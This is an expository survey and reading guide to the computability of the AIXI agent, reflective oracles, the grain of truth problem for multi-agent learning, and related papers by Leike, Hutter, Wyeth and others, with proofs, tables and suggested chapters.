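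Leike and Hutter show the difference with two actions. Action α earns a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β earns 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the recursive definition, α is worth a hundred times as much as β. Under the iterative definition, α is worth nothing because the environment always ends after it, so the agent chooses β. The two definitions agree for any environment that never loses probability, but they disagree for AIXI because ξ does.

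Hutter's 2005 book uses the iterative definition for infinite-horizon AIXI. Leike and Hutter call this definition the natural adaptation of game-tree search to random environments. Leike describes the change to the recursive definition as a minor technical correction, but it lowers AIXI by a level in the hierarchy.

To see why, suppose we calculate the value up to step m and then let m grow. For the recursive value, increasing m only adds nonnegative rewards, so we can approximate the unnormalised value from below. Dividing it by Γₜ and the probability of the history gives a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions, which is limit computable. For the iterative value, increasing m adds some rewards but removes all rewards from runs that have ended in the meantime. The totals can therefore rise and fall, and we can approximate each one only from below. A machine with oracle K can compute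 each total to any precision, and the totals converge, so the iterative value is Δ3. The measure mixture is harder than M for the same reason.

The recursive definition treats the end of the environment like a reward of 0 at every later step, so adding a constant to every reward can change which outcome is best. If we subtracted 1 from every reward, for example, all rewards would be at most 0 and ending would become the best outcome. We can also treat lost probability as a gap in the prediction. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the recursive value equals the lowest expected reward over all ways of filling in the missing predictions. If the lowest possible reward is 1, the two values differ because the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, while the recursive definition counts 0.

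### Ties between two actions

Even when a program can calculate the values to any precision, it may not be able to find the best action. Suppose the history encodes the number of a program e, and γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, counting t from the agent's next action. If the agent takes α, it earns ½ at every step. If it takes β, it earns the same, except that it earns 1 at step s if e halts on its own number after exactly s steps.

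This environment is computable, since running e for s steps gives the reward at step s. The value of α is ½, and the value of β is ½ + 2⁻ˢ⁻¹ if e halts at step s and ½ if e never halts. An optimal agent that prefers α in a tie takes β exactly when e is in K, so no program can compute its choices.

An agent that is allowed to lose up to 0.004 in value avoids this difficulty. It runs e for six steps, then takes β if e has halted and α otherwise. If e halts later, taking α loses at most 2⁻⁸, which is just under 0.004.

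We could also avoid the problem in this environment by preferring β in a tie, because β is never worse. But no computable agent is optimal, however it breaks ties, if the extra reward instead goes to β when e halts with output 1 and to α when e halts with output 0. If some program always picked an optimal action, we could write a program d that takes e as input, runs the agent's program on the history for e, and outputs 0 if the agent takes β and 1 if it takes α. When we run d on its own number, it halts and the extra reward goes to the action the agent didn't take, so the agent's action was not optimal.

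AIXI's values are only limit computable, so a program can compute guesses that converge to them but can't bound the error. If two actions tie, each one's guess can be higher infinitely often, and a program that always picks the action with the higher guess never settles on one. It can settle if it switches only when another action's guess is higher by more than some margin δ. Once all the guesses are within δ/4 of the true values, each switch raises the true value by more than δ/2, so the program switches only finitely many times and ends with an action at most δ worse than the best. This is why a near-optimal recursive AIXI is limit computable.

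Small losses can still add up over time, and the printed proof overlooks this. Leike and Hutter define an ε-optimal policy as one whose value is always within ε of the best. Their construction estimates each action's value to within ε/2, rounds to a grid, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose action α always gives a reward of 0.96, action β always gives 0, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05. Taking β once and α afterwards lowers the value by only 0.0096, and rounding gives both actions an estimate of 0.95. If the agent prefers β in a tie, it takes β at every step and never gets any reward. The theorem still holds, because we can repair the proof by allowing a loss of ε/4 at the first step, ε/8 at the second and so on, which keeps the total below ε.

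### The levels of the agents

The table gives Leike and Hutter's results for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. "Hard" marks a lower bound.

| Agent | Value | Optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AINU | Iterative | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AIXI | Iterative | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
| AINU | Recursive | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI | Recursive | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
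| AIMU | Either | Δ2 | Δ1 |

In the upper bounds, a near-optimal policy is at the same level as the value function, and an exactly optimal policy is one level higher because actions can tie in value. AIMU has the lowest bounds because its environment never loses probability. This makes the environment estimable, so a program can plan far enough ahead to get within ε of the optimal value. AIMU's upper bounds also require a computable discount function.

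With a finite lifetime, the horizon no longer has to grow, and the iterative agents drop to the levels of the recursive ones. Hutter writes on the web page for his 2005 book that AIXI's actions are limit computable for any fixed lifetime. This is true, but only because a fixed lifetime involves finitely many histories, so some program contains a table of the right actions. If we instead approximate the values from Hutter's formula and always choose the action with the highest value, our choice may alternate forever between tied actions. Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime as an input.

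The proof that near-optimal iterative AIXI is Π2-hard shows how the iterative definition makes AIXI harder to compute. Take a Π2 set A, so that n is in A exactly when for every t there is a k that satisfies a computable condition on n, t and k. After a history that encodes n, action α earns ½ at every step forever. Action β earns 1 at each step, but before each reward the environment searches for a k for the next t. If there is none, the search never stops and the agent receives nothing more. Under the iterative definition, β has value 1 if n is in A and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier proof for c.e. sets, Leike and Hutter give this environment so much weight in the mixture that any near-optimal agent has to choose correctly, so its choices decide A.

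The argument doesn't work for the recursive value, because that value includes rewards received before the end. If n isn't in A but the failing search comes late, β is still worth nearly 1. The agent should take β in that case too, so its choice doesn't reveal whether n is in A.

For recursive AINU, the Π2 bound depends on an exact tie. The environment is a mixture of infinitely many environments, and action β earns 1 forever in all of them. In the ith, action α also earns 1 forever if a certain search succeeds and otherwise earns nothing. The two actions tie exactly when every search succeeds, which is a Π2 condition, and an agent that breaks ties in favor of α then takes α. But always taking β is also optimal in this environment, and a trivial program can compute that policy. So the bound applies to one way of breaking ties, not to every optimal policy. The Σ3 bound for iterative AINU has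 the same limitation. The lower bounds for near-optimal policies don't have it, since they hold for every policy close enough to optimal.

The proof with ties also does not carry over to AIXI. The mixture ξ contains every other environment as well, and the two actions would need to have exactly equal value in those too. A large enough difference in one environment can force a near-optimal agent's choice, but an exact tie disappears if any other environment shifts the balance slightly.

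This matters for the best-known result in the AIXI paper, that AIXI is not limit computable. The lower bounds prove this for iterative AIXI on a specially built universal machine. For recursive AIXI, the lower bound is only Σ1, and a Σ1-hard policy can still be limit computable (Δ2). Leike repeats the claim in the thesis, which uses the recursive value by default, but the bounds there don't rule out a limit-computable optimal policy. In the abstract of the journal version, Leike and Hutter say they prove matching lower bounds "in most cases".

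For agents that seek knowledge instead of reward, the computability bounds are also weaker when value can fall as the horizon grows. Leike and Hutter (2015) derived bounds for two such agents in their Solomonoff paper. One seeks percepts that are hard to predict, and the other seeks information about which environment is true. With a finite horizon, both are Δ3 when optimal and Δ2 when nearly optimal. With an infinite discounted horizon, Leike can prove only bounds one level higher, because entropy, the measure of unpredictability, may fall as the agent looks further ahead.

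### A proof in small steps

All the upper bounds on policies are Δ levels because any policy that is Σn or Πn is also Δn. Leike and Hutter's short proof of this is a good test of whether a reader has learned enough about the hierarchy, since each step uses one textbook fact. Suppose φ(h, a) is a Σn formula that is true exactly when the policy takes action a after history h.

| Step | Fact it uses |
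|---|---|
| Treat the policy as a set of numbers, one for each pair (h, a) for which φ is true | A single number can encode a pair |
| Replace "the policy takes a" with "the policy takes none of the other actions" | A policy takes exactly one action after each history |
| "The policy takes a′" is Σn, so its negation is Πn | Negation exchanges ∃ and ∀ |
| Join the negations for all a′ other than a into one Πn formula | Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind merge |
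| The policy is both Σn and Πn, so it is Δn | Definition of Δn |

If φ is Πn, the same steps give a Σn formula. Section 1.4 of Nies and section 4.1 of Soare's 2016 book cover the facts about quantifiers. For n = 1, the result is a standard exercise. If a program can list the pairs (h, a) of a policy, another can compute the policy by running the first until it lists a pair that begins with h.

The proof needs the set of actions to be finite only when φ is Πn. With infinitely many actions, a policy could take action s if program e halts on its own number after exactly s steps, and action 0 if it never halts. The pairs of program and action form a Π1 set, since we can check a pair with s > 0 by running e for s steps, and a pair with action 0 requires only that e never halt. But the policy decides K, the set of programs that halt on their own number, so it isn't computable.

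### What is still open

Cole Wyeth calls the gaps in these bounds serious. He asks where exactly AIXI lies above Δ1 and at or below Δ4, and whether it is complete for any level. For recursive AIXI, the upper bound is already Δ3. He considers the level of the near-optimal versions particularly important, because he has a limit-computable approximation in mind when he asks how AIXI would behave as part of the real world.

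With the specially built machine in Leike and Hutter's proof, every policy close enough to optimal decides the halting problem, K. At least one such policy is also computable from K, so that policy is exactly as powerful as K. For an ordinary universal machine, their theorem shows only that exactly optimal AIXI isn't computable.

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter proved that the optimal recursive value at the start of the agent's life is lower semicomputable, provided that rewards aren't negative and 0 is among them. A program can list policies, approximate each one's value from below, and keep the highest number so far. The result extends to any continuous, lower semicomputable measure of how good an infinite history is, if the expected value is calculated by treating lost probability as ignorance and assuming the worst. But they note that it doesn't directly improve the bound for near-optimal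 AIXI, for which limit computability was already enough. After the agent has observed something, Bayesian updating requires division, so the value may no longer be lower semicomputable.

Two of Wyeth's posts from 2026 bear on the same questions. In June he linked to a journal article under the heading "The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions". Leike and Hutter's definition of that hierarchy needs repair. In August he posted "An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures". A normalised mixture of measures loses no probability, so the two definitions of value would agree for an agent that used one. Neither title indicates that the work settles AIXI's exact level, which still appears to be an open question.

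### Claims about AIXI that later work revised

Hutter writes on the page for his 2005 book that there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proves in his thesis that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

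The other main argument relied on a prior-weighted average over environments, and Leike shows how much the result depends on the weights. Under what he calls a dogmatic prior, the agent believes that any departure from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. It then follows that policy as long as the policy earns some reward, so it never finds out that the belief is false. By contrast, the choice of universal machine matters little for pure prediction, because a predictor receives the same data whatever it believes.

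*From AGI to ASI* presents the older view that AIXI automatically resolves the conflict between exploring and using what it already knows. Leike objects that AIXI may explore too little. He recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. He proves that this agent's expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI lacks this property in general. Leike also constructs a limit-computable agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and whose shortfall, averaged over time, tends to zero.

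Another revision concerns AIXItl, the computable agent in chapter 7 of the 2005 book, which searches for proofs that a program of length at most l performs well within t steps. Leike writes that AIXItl doesn't converge to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter cite a theorem in the 2024 book that it does, and add that this depends on the strength of the proof system. The limit-computable approximation is a better starting point for a reader who wants a computable one that doesn't depend on a choice of axioms.

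### Which of the three to read

Hutter's 2005 book is still the fullest account of AIXI as he first conceived it. Chapter 5 defines the agent and discusses how to choose a horizon, and chapter 6 shows how prediction, games, function minimisation and supervised learning fit the model. Those reading it for the target papers are better off replacing the value function in Definition 5.30 with the recursive one, and treating the optimality claims as statements about a given prior. Several chapters end with open problems, some with cash prizes. The largest prize, up to 500 euros, is for bounds on how much value AIXI loses while it learns.

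Wyeth recommends the 2024 book by Hutter and colleagues as the first introduction to AIXI. He finds it much more readable than Hutter's earlier book, with fewer dry convergence results, though some definitions are slightly less detailed. He also finds its treatment of convergence less optimistic, since it came out after Leike's work on bad priors. Chapters 6 and 7 introduce agents and AIXI, chapter 8 covers optimality, and chapter 10 covers several agents at once. Readers of the target papers don't need chapters 4, 5, 11 and 12, which cover practical approximations, though a programmer may enjoy them most.

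Leike's thesis is the best of the three for checking proofs. Chapter 2 fixes notation, and chapter 3 studies when a predictor's beliefs come to agree with the truth. Chapter 4 sets up the agent and proves facts that the AIXI paper takes from Hutter's 2005 book. One is that a fixed policy's value in a mixture is a weighted average of its values in the component environments. Hutter states this without proof, and for the iterative value. Another is on-policy convergence, meaning that an agent eventually estimates the value of its own policy correctly. Leike's version is stronger than Hutter's because it holds with probability one, not just on average.

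The proof that AIXI isn't computable uses both facts. Suppose AIXI were computable. Then an environment could simulate it and give reward only after the agent departs from the simulated choices. If the simulation is correct, AIXI never departs and gets no reward, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value approaches zero. But departing has a value of at least w(μ), the environment's weight in the mixture, which is a fixed positive number. Once the estimate falls below w(μ), AIXI would depart, which contradicts the assumption that the simulation is correct.

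| Target paper | Needed | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and Hutter on AIXI | Thesis 4.1, 4.2 | Thesis 6.3, 6.4; Hutter 2005, chapter 5 |
| Leike and Hutter on Solomonoff | Thesis 4.1 to 4.3 | Thesis 5.4, 6.2, 6.5, 6.6 |
| Fallenstein and colleagues | None | None |
| Leike and colleagues | Thesis 4.1 to 4.3, 5.4.3 | Thesis 5.2.2, chapter 7 |
| Wyeth and colleagues | Thesis 4.1, 4.2 | Thesis chapter 7; 2024 book, chapter 10 |
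| Meulemans and colleagues | Thesis 4.1 to 4.3.1 | 2024 book, chapters 6, 7 and 10 |
| Kusum | None | Hutter 2005, chapters 2 and 3 |

Section 6.3 of the thesis is itself a target, and it has the same two prerequisite sections as the AIXI paper. Readers who prefer to learn the definitions from a textbook can read chapters 6 and 7 of the 2024 book instead of section 4.1.

Two changes in the thesis can cause confusion. Section 6.4 introduces W for the iterative value, but the proof about the two actions α and β still has V, left over from the 2015 paper. In chapter 6, an environment is a program that approximates the probability of the whole sequence from below, while in chapter 7 it approximates the probability of the next percept from below. Chapter 7's requirement is stricter, but the mixture of all environments that meet it is no longer lower semicomputable, so AIXI's bounds from chapter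 6 don't automatically apply there. Meulemans and colleagues give another reason to go beyond the original class. AIXI isn't lower semicomputable, so that class can't contain an environment with a second AIXI in it.

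## Reflective oracles

AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI, and giving both agents the halting set K as an oracle doesn't help. An agent with K can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict another agent that uses K. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with every oracle whose answers are fixed. A machine with such an oracle can't compute the best predictor for the programs that use it, and replacing the oracle with its jump recreates the problem for programs that use the jump. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with an oracle that answers some questions at random.

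### Machines with coins and an oracle

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also toss coins and query an oracle O. The oracle answers 0 or 1, and its answers may be random. Each answer is independent of earlier ones, so a machine that repeats a query may get a different answer. We can describe O completely by giving the probability that it answers 1 to each query.

For a machine T with oracle O, let λ(a | x) be the probability that T halts and outputs the bit a when its input is the history x. If T sometimes runs forever, λ(0 | x) and λ(1 | x) add up to less than one.

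A query is a triple (T, x, p) of a machine, a history and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, using the same oracle, outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. Leike and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If λ(1 | x) > p, then O always answers 1.
- If λ(0 | x) > 1 − p, then O always answers 0.

If neither condition applies, O may give either answer or choose at random. For a machine that always halts, this happens only when λ(1 | x) is exactly p. For a machine that may run forever, it can happen over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. O must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, but may answer either way for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

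Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which O has a single threshold q for each machine and history. O answers 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and it may answer at random when p = q. In the example, q is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. They call such an O a step reflective oracle, and Kusum uses the same definition.

The threshold q turns a semimeasure into a measure. We treat q as the probability of a 1 and 1 − q as the probability of a 0, so the probability T loses by running forever goes to one bit or the other. This is called completing T. A machine with the oracle can find q by binary search. If the search queries q itself, the answer may be random, but q is an endpoint of both halves of the range, so the search still converges to it.

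We can therefore list all the machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, complete each one, and get a list of probability measures that a machine with O can estimate to any precision. Without an oracle, no program can list the estimable measures.

### The machine that does the opposite

Let T be the machine that makes the query (T, empty history, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. The recursion theorem lets T write down its own description. If O answers 1 with probability r, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

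1. If r < ½, then T outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. A reflective oracle must then always answer 1, so r = 1, which contradicts r < ½.
2. If r > ½, then T outputs 0 with probability greater than ½. The oracle must then always answer 0, so r = 0, which contradicts r > ½.
3. If r = ½, then T outputs each bit with probability exactly ½. Neither condition applies, so a fair coin toss is consistent.

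Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin toss. If T uses another threshold p, the same reasoning gives r = 1 − p. With p = 0.9, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1, and T outputs 1 with probability 0.9.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the same effect to derive Nash equilibria. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It builds a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u(1) − u(0))/2, and takes the action that the oracle returns for E with threshold ½. This is the better action, or either one if they tie. To simulate an opponent of the same kind, E only has to make the opponent's single oracle query, so two agents can reason about each other without an infinite regress.

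In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads (action 1). Player 1's machine outputs 1 with probability b, and player 2's with probability 1 − a. If b were above ½, the oracle would make player 1 always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, making b = 0, a contradiction. Any other value of a or b except ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so a = b = ½, the game's only Nash equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, each one corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

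### Existence by a fixed point

The oracle's answers depend on the machines' outputs, which depend on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some assignment of answers is consistent.

Picture a table with two kinds of entry. For each machine M, including the current contents of its memory, eval(M) is a proposed probability that M will output 1. For each query (M, p), query(M, p) is a proposed probability that the oracle answers 1. We revise the table by running every machine for one step:

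- If M halts with output 1 or 0, its new eval is that output.
- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, its new eval is the old eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin or queries the oracle, its new eval is the average of the old evals of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The new query(M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p.

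Because of the last rule, a table can have many revisions. If a table is one of its own revisions, its query entries describe a reflective oracle.

The right answer to a query jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passes p, so the best-known fixed-point theorems, which are about continuous functions, don't apply. Kakutani's theorem applies to set-valued maps, which assign a set of values to each point. These sets must be convex, meaning they contain everything between any two of their members. The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 isn't, so the proof needs an oracle that can randomise. The theorem also requires every table to have at least one revision, and the revisions to behave well under limits. The table has infinitely many entries, so Fallenstein and colleagues need Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

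If M loops forever, the rules only require its eval to stay the same from step to step, so any number satisfies them and the oracle can complete such machines arbitrarily.

Nash's theorem is enough to show that consistent answers exist for a finite set of queries, provided the machines ask the oracle only those queries and make at most B calls each. With n queries, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium gives consistent answers. For the machine that does the opposite, n and B are both 1, so there are three players. The main player's mixed strategy is the oracle's answer. A copy player provides an independent sample of that answer, and an auxiliary player keeps the copy's probability equal to the main player's.

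### A search that converges to an oracle

The fixed-point theorem doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues describe a program whose guesses converge to a reflective oracle, which makes that oracle limit computable.

The program lists all queries and works with partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, which approximates the probability of answering 1. A partial oracle at level k extends one at level k − 1 if their values differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ on each of the first k − 1 queries.

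To test a partial oracle, the program simulates the machines in the first k queries for k steps each. It stops a simulation if the machine makes a query that isn't yet on the list. When the partial oracle gives a query the value v, the simulated oracle answers 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. With the remaining probability, the simulation stops. The program then computes each machine's output probabilities and checks the two conditions for reflectivity. If a partial oracle fails, the program tries another, and if none of the extensions works, it backtracks.

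Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ makes the simulated output probabilities underestimates that never fall as the program moves to higher levels. So once a simulation shows that T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, this remains true for every later extension. The 2016 paper subtracts only 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is too little to prevent an extension from lowering some of the probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues correct this by subtracting 2⁻ᵏ.

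For the machine that does the opposite, only ½ and its two neighbours on the grid pass the test once the machine's query is on the list and its run fits within k steps. At level 10, these three values are 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024.

Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the program returns to any given level only finitely often, and its choice there eventually stops changing. The proof that the search never runs out of options takes a reflective oracle, which exists by the fixed-point theorem, and rounds its values to the grid. The construction therefore relies on the earlier existence proof. The low basis theorem gives a stronger result with a shorter proof.

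### Why it can't decide halting

A program can approximate the oracle, which may be surprising because the oracle seems to provide information about whether machines halt. Suppose we build a machine that runs program e and outputs 1 if e halts, and then query the oracle about this machine with threshold ½. The oracle must answer 1 if e halts, but it may also answer 1 if e never halts, because the machine then has no output. So we can't tell from an answer of 1 whether e halts, although an answer of 0 would show that it never does.

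Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works with every reflective oracle. Suppose one did, and let O be the limit-computable oracle.

1. The method is a machine that gives the right answer with probability above ½, so a query about it with threshold ½ decides halting with certainty.
2. Anything that decides halting can compute the limits of a program's guesses, so a machine can now compute O's probability for any query to within ⅓ without querying O about it.
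3. Let T compute the probability that O answers 1 when asked whether T outputs 1 with probability above ½. T outputs 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise.
4. T's output involves no chance, so O's answer must be 0 or 1 with certainty. An accuracy of ⅓ is enough to tell which, and T outputs the opposite. This is a contradiction.

In the earlier machine, the oracle could escape by tossing a coin, but here T computes the coin's bias instead of tossing it.

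The proof rules out such a method for any limit-computable reflective oracle, but other reflective oracles can decide halting. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a machine never halts, an oracle can complete it in any way. Some reflective oracle therefore completes such a machine so that, on input e, it outputs 1 if program e halts and 0 if it doesn't.

### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeat a game forever and act optimally given their beliefs eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. The players must see each other's actions, and their beliefs must contain a grain of truth, which roughly means that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

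The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, when every player's beliefs cover the whole class, each player has an optimal strategy within it. Otherwise, a player who acts optimally would follow a strategy outside the class the others consider possible.

Small classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains all strategies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some strategy in the class is a best response. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class. The class of all strategies is too large because it is uncountable, so no mixture can give every member a positive weight.

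With a reflective oracle O, we can use the class of all strategies that a machine with O can compute. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as optimal strategies for beliefs about the class. An agent can break ties between actions by querying O, as in matching pennies, so these optimal strategies stay in the class even when actions tie. If O is limit computable, so are these strategies.

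Several theorems from the 1990s and 2000s seem to rule this out. John Nachbar's apply to any class with four properties. One is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class lacks this property. Their counterexample is a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the tth machine and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this one never takes.

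Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if we add a small random real number to each payoff, because exact ties then have probability zero and rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real payoffs fall outside their setting, and that the oracle can create exact ties. For example, a machine can query the oracle at every step for the bit to which a universal mixture ξ over the reflective class gives the higher probability, and output the other bit. Any prediction by ξ other than exactly ½ is then wrong by more than ½. Because the machine belongs to the class, the usual convergence bound allows only finitely many such errors, on average fewer than 28 for a machine with a 20-bit description, ignoring the constant. After that, ξ's prediction is exactly ½.

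### What the 2025 paper adds

Leike and colleagues defined their oracle only for machines that output bits, so an action or percept must be encoded as several bits. Wyeth and colleagues let the oracle handle any finite alphabet, with one threshold for each symbol and all thresholds adding up to one. They also give symbols types, so that the oracle completes one machine to a distribution over actions and another to a distribution over percepts. Separate oracles for the two types wouldn't work, because each would have to answer questions about the other. Both existence proofs carry over with small changes.

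The larger repair is to the 2016 paper's treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. The paper says that their conclusion follows immediately, provided the players know that the others are Bayesian, but it doesn't construct the class of strategies that the conclusion needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

The hard part is finding one strategy ζ in the class that dominates all the others, so that it can represent a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. A weighted average with weights such as 2⁻ᴷ, which add up to less than one, gives the next action a probability that is a quotient of two quantities we can only approximate from below. As with M, approximations of this quotient may go up and down. The solution is a machine Q whose completed version is ζ. Q instead divides by the probability that ζ assigns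 to the history, which it can estimate by querying the oracle about itself, again using the recursion theorem.

If every player uses ζ as its belief about each opponent, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that, from some time on, the distribution of play is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

This works because the players know the rules of the game. If they don't, Bayesian players can get stuck. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the players of matching pennies don't know what game they are playing. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the time. Each could do better but believes that any change would bring zero reward forever, so neither changes.

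Players who use Thompson sampling do converge. In any computable game, even an unknown one, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to one. The 2016 paper allows any lower semicomputable weights, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent has to draw an environment at random, and if the weights add up to less than one, the draw may never finish. Their version of the theorem therefore requires weights that add up to one and that a program can estimate, which rules out the usual weights 2⁻ᴷ.

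All of these results assume that every player uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. Every estimable measure belongs to the reflective class whichever oracle we choose, and they leave computability theorists the question of whether any other measure also belongs to it for every oracle.

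### Predicting from part of a model

Kusum uses the same tools for prediction alone. Here ξ is a predictor in the reflective class that dominates every measure in it. For every history, an incomplete model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is a 1. The bounds might be 0.6 and 0.8 after some histories, and 0 and 1, which rule nothing out, after others. The bounds must be computable, but the process that generates the data needn't be.

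Kusum proves that ξ's predictions approach the permitted intervals with probability one whenever the data come from a process that satisfies the bounds. The proof compares ξ with a hypothesis that makes the same prediction as ξ when that prediction is inside the interval, and otherwise predicts the nearest endpoint. If the interval is from 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ predicts 0.5, the hypothesis predicts 0.6.

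- A machine with O can compute this hypothesis from ξ's predictions, so it belongs to the class and ξ dominates it.
- By the loss bound, the hypothesis can beat ξ by only a limited amount in total.
- Each time ξ's prediction is a distance d outside the interval, the hypothesis gains at least 2d² on average.

The expected sum of d² is therefore at most (k + C)(ln 2)/2, where k is the length of the shortest description of the bounds and C is a constant. For a 20-bit description, ignoring C, this is about 6.93, the same as for ordinary prediction with a fully specified computable source. The argument fails for Solomonoff's M because a hypothesis built from M's predictions might not be lower semicomputable, in which case M might not dominate it.

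The theorem covers sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. Normalised M also learns that rule, but its known bound contains the factor 2²ᵏ, whereas Kusum's bound grows in proportion to k. Kusum's result also covers rules that give only a probability for the selected bits. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M learns such rules, and that question is still open. If O is limit computable, ξ's predictions are too, so in this respect they are no harder to compute than M's.

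Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, including one that an adversary builds from its predictions. If ξ keeps predicting a 1 with probability between 0.69 and 0.71, the proportion of 1s at those steps eventually gets as close as we like to that range. The count gives less weight to predictions near the ends of the range because a program can't decide whether a real number is exactly on a boundary. If the errors didn't average out, a hypothesis that bet against them would beat ξ by an unlimited amount.

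Kusum constructs another predictor whose probabilities can be used to compute every hypothesis in the class. Kusum sets aside the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, and uses each to store one number. To store a hypothesis's probability of 0.6 at one of these histories, the predictor gives the next bit a ⅓ + 0.6/3, or about 0.533, probability of being 1. Any sequence begins with at most one of these histories, so this lowers the probability of a string by at most a factor of three.

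### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues drop AIXI's division between agent and environment. Their agents use hypotheses about whole universes, including the agent itself, so an agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. One reason for this change is that an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its choice to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

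Such agents need a class of universes that includes every computable universe and every universe obtained by placing these agents in a computable environment. Meulemans and colleagues also want the class to contain as few other incomputable universes as possible. They give two solutions. One uses the reflective oracle, and the other uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor (RUI), which answers questions about a single universal mixture over the machines that use it.

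| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Machine, history, threshold | History, next bit, threshold |
| Probability lost by running forever | Oracle may give it to either bit | Left out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Oracle calls per action | Unlimited | Bounded |
| Planning | Infinite horizon | Fixed number of steps |

The RUI is closer to Solomonoff induction, because machines that never halt add nothing to its predictions. With a reflective oracle, these machines add arbitrary amounts, though Meulemans and colleagues say this doesn't affect convergence in computable environments. The reflective oracle is better for studying optimal long-term planning.

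Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles for a related agent, Self-AIXI, which chooses each action by predicting its own later behaviour instead of planning it. The original 2023 paper on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class it predicts over, and the reflective class satisfies this assumption. The proof that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI also requires a condition on how the agent predicts after unusual actions. Meulemans and colleagues show that, in their setting, mixtures with Solomonoff's prior violate this condition.

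### Background the computability books don't teach

Much of what these papers assume comes from outside computability theory.

| Paper | From computability and complexity | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues | Oracle machines, recursion theorem | Fixed points of set-valued maps, Nash equilibrium |
| Leike and colleagues | The same, limit computability, semimeasures | Measure on infinite sequences, repeated games, Thompson sampling |
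| Wyeth and colleagues | The same | All of the above |
| Kusum | Kolmogorov complexity, names of real numbers | Measure on infinite sequences, Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Kolmogorov complexity, monotone machines | Repeated games, evidential decision theory |

The source for set-valued maps is Ky Fan's six-page paper, *Fixed-Point and Minimax Theorems in Locally Convex Topological Linear Spaces* (1952). Most readers can skip it, because Appendix C of the paper by Wyeth and colleagues states the theorem and checks each of its conditions. Rudin's *Functional Analysis* explains the spaces involved.

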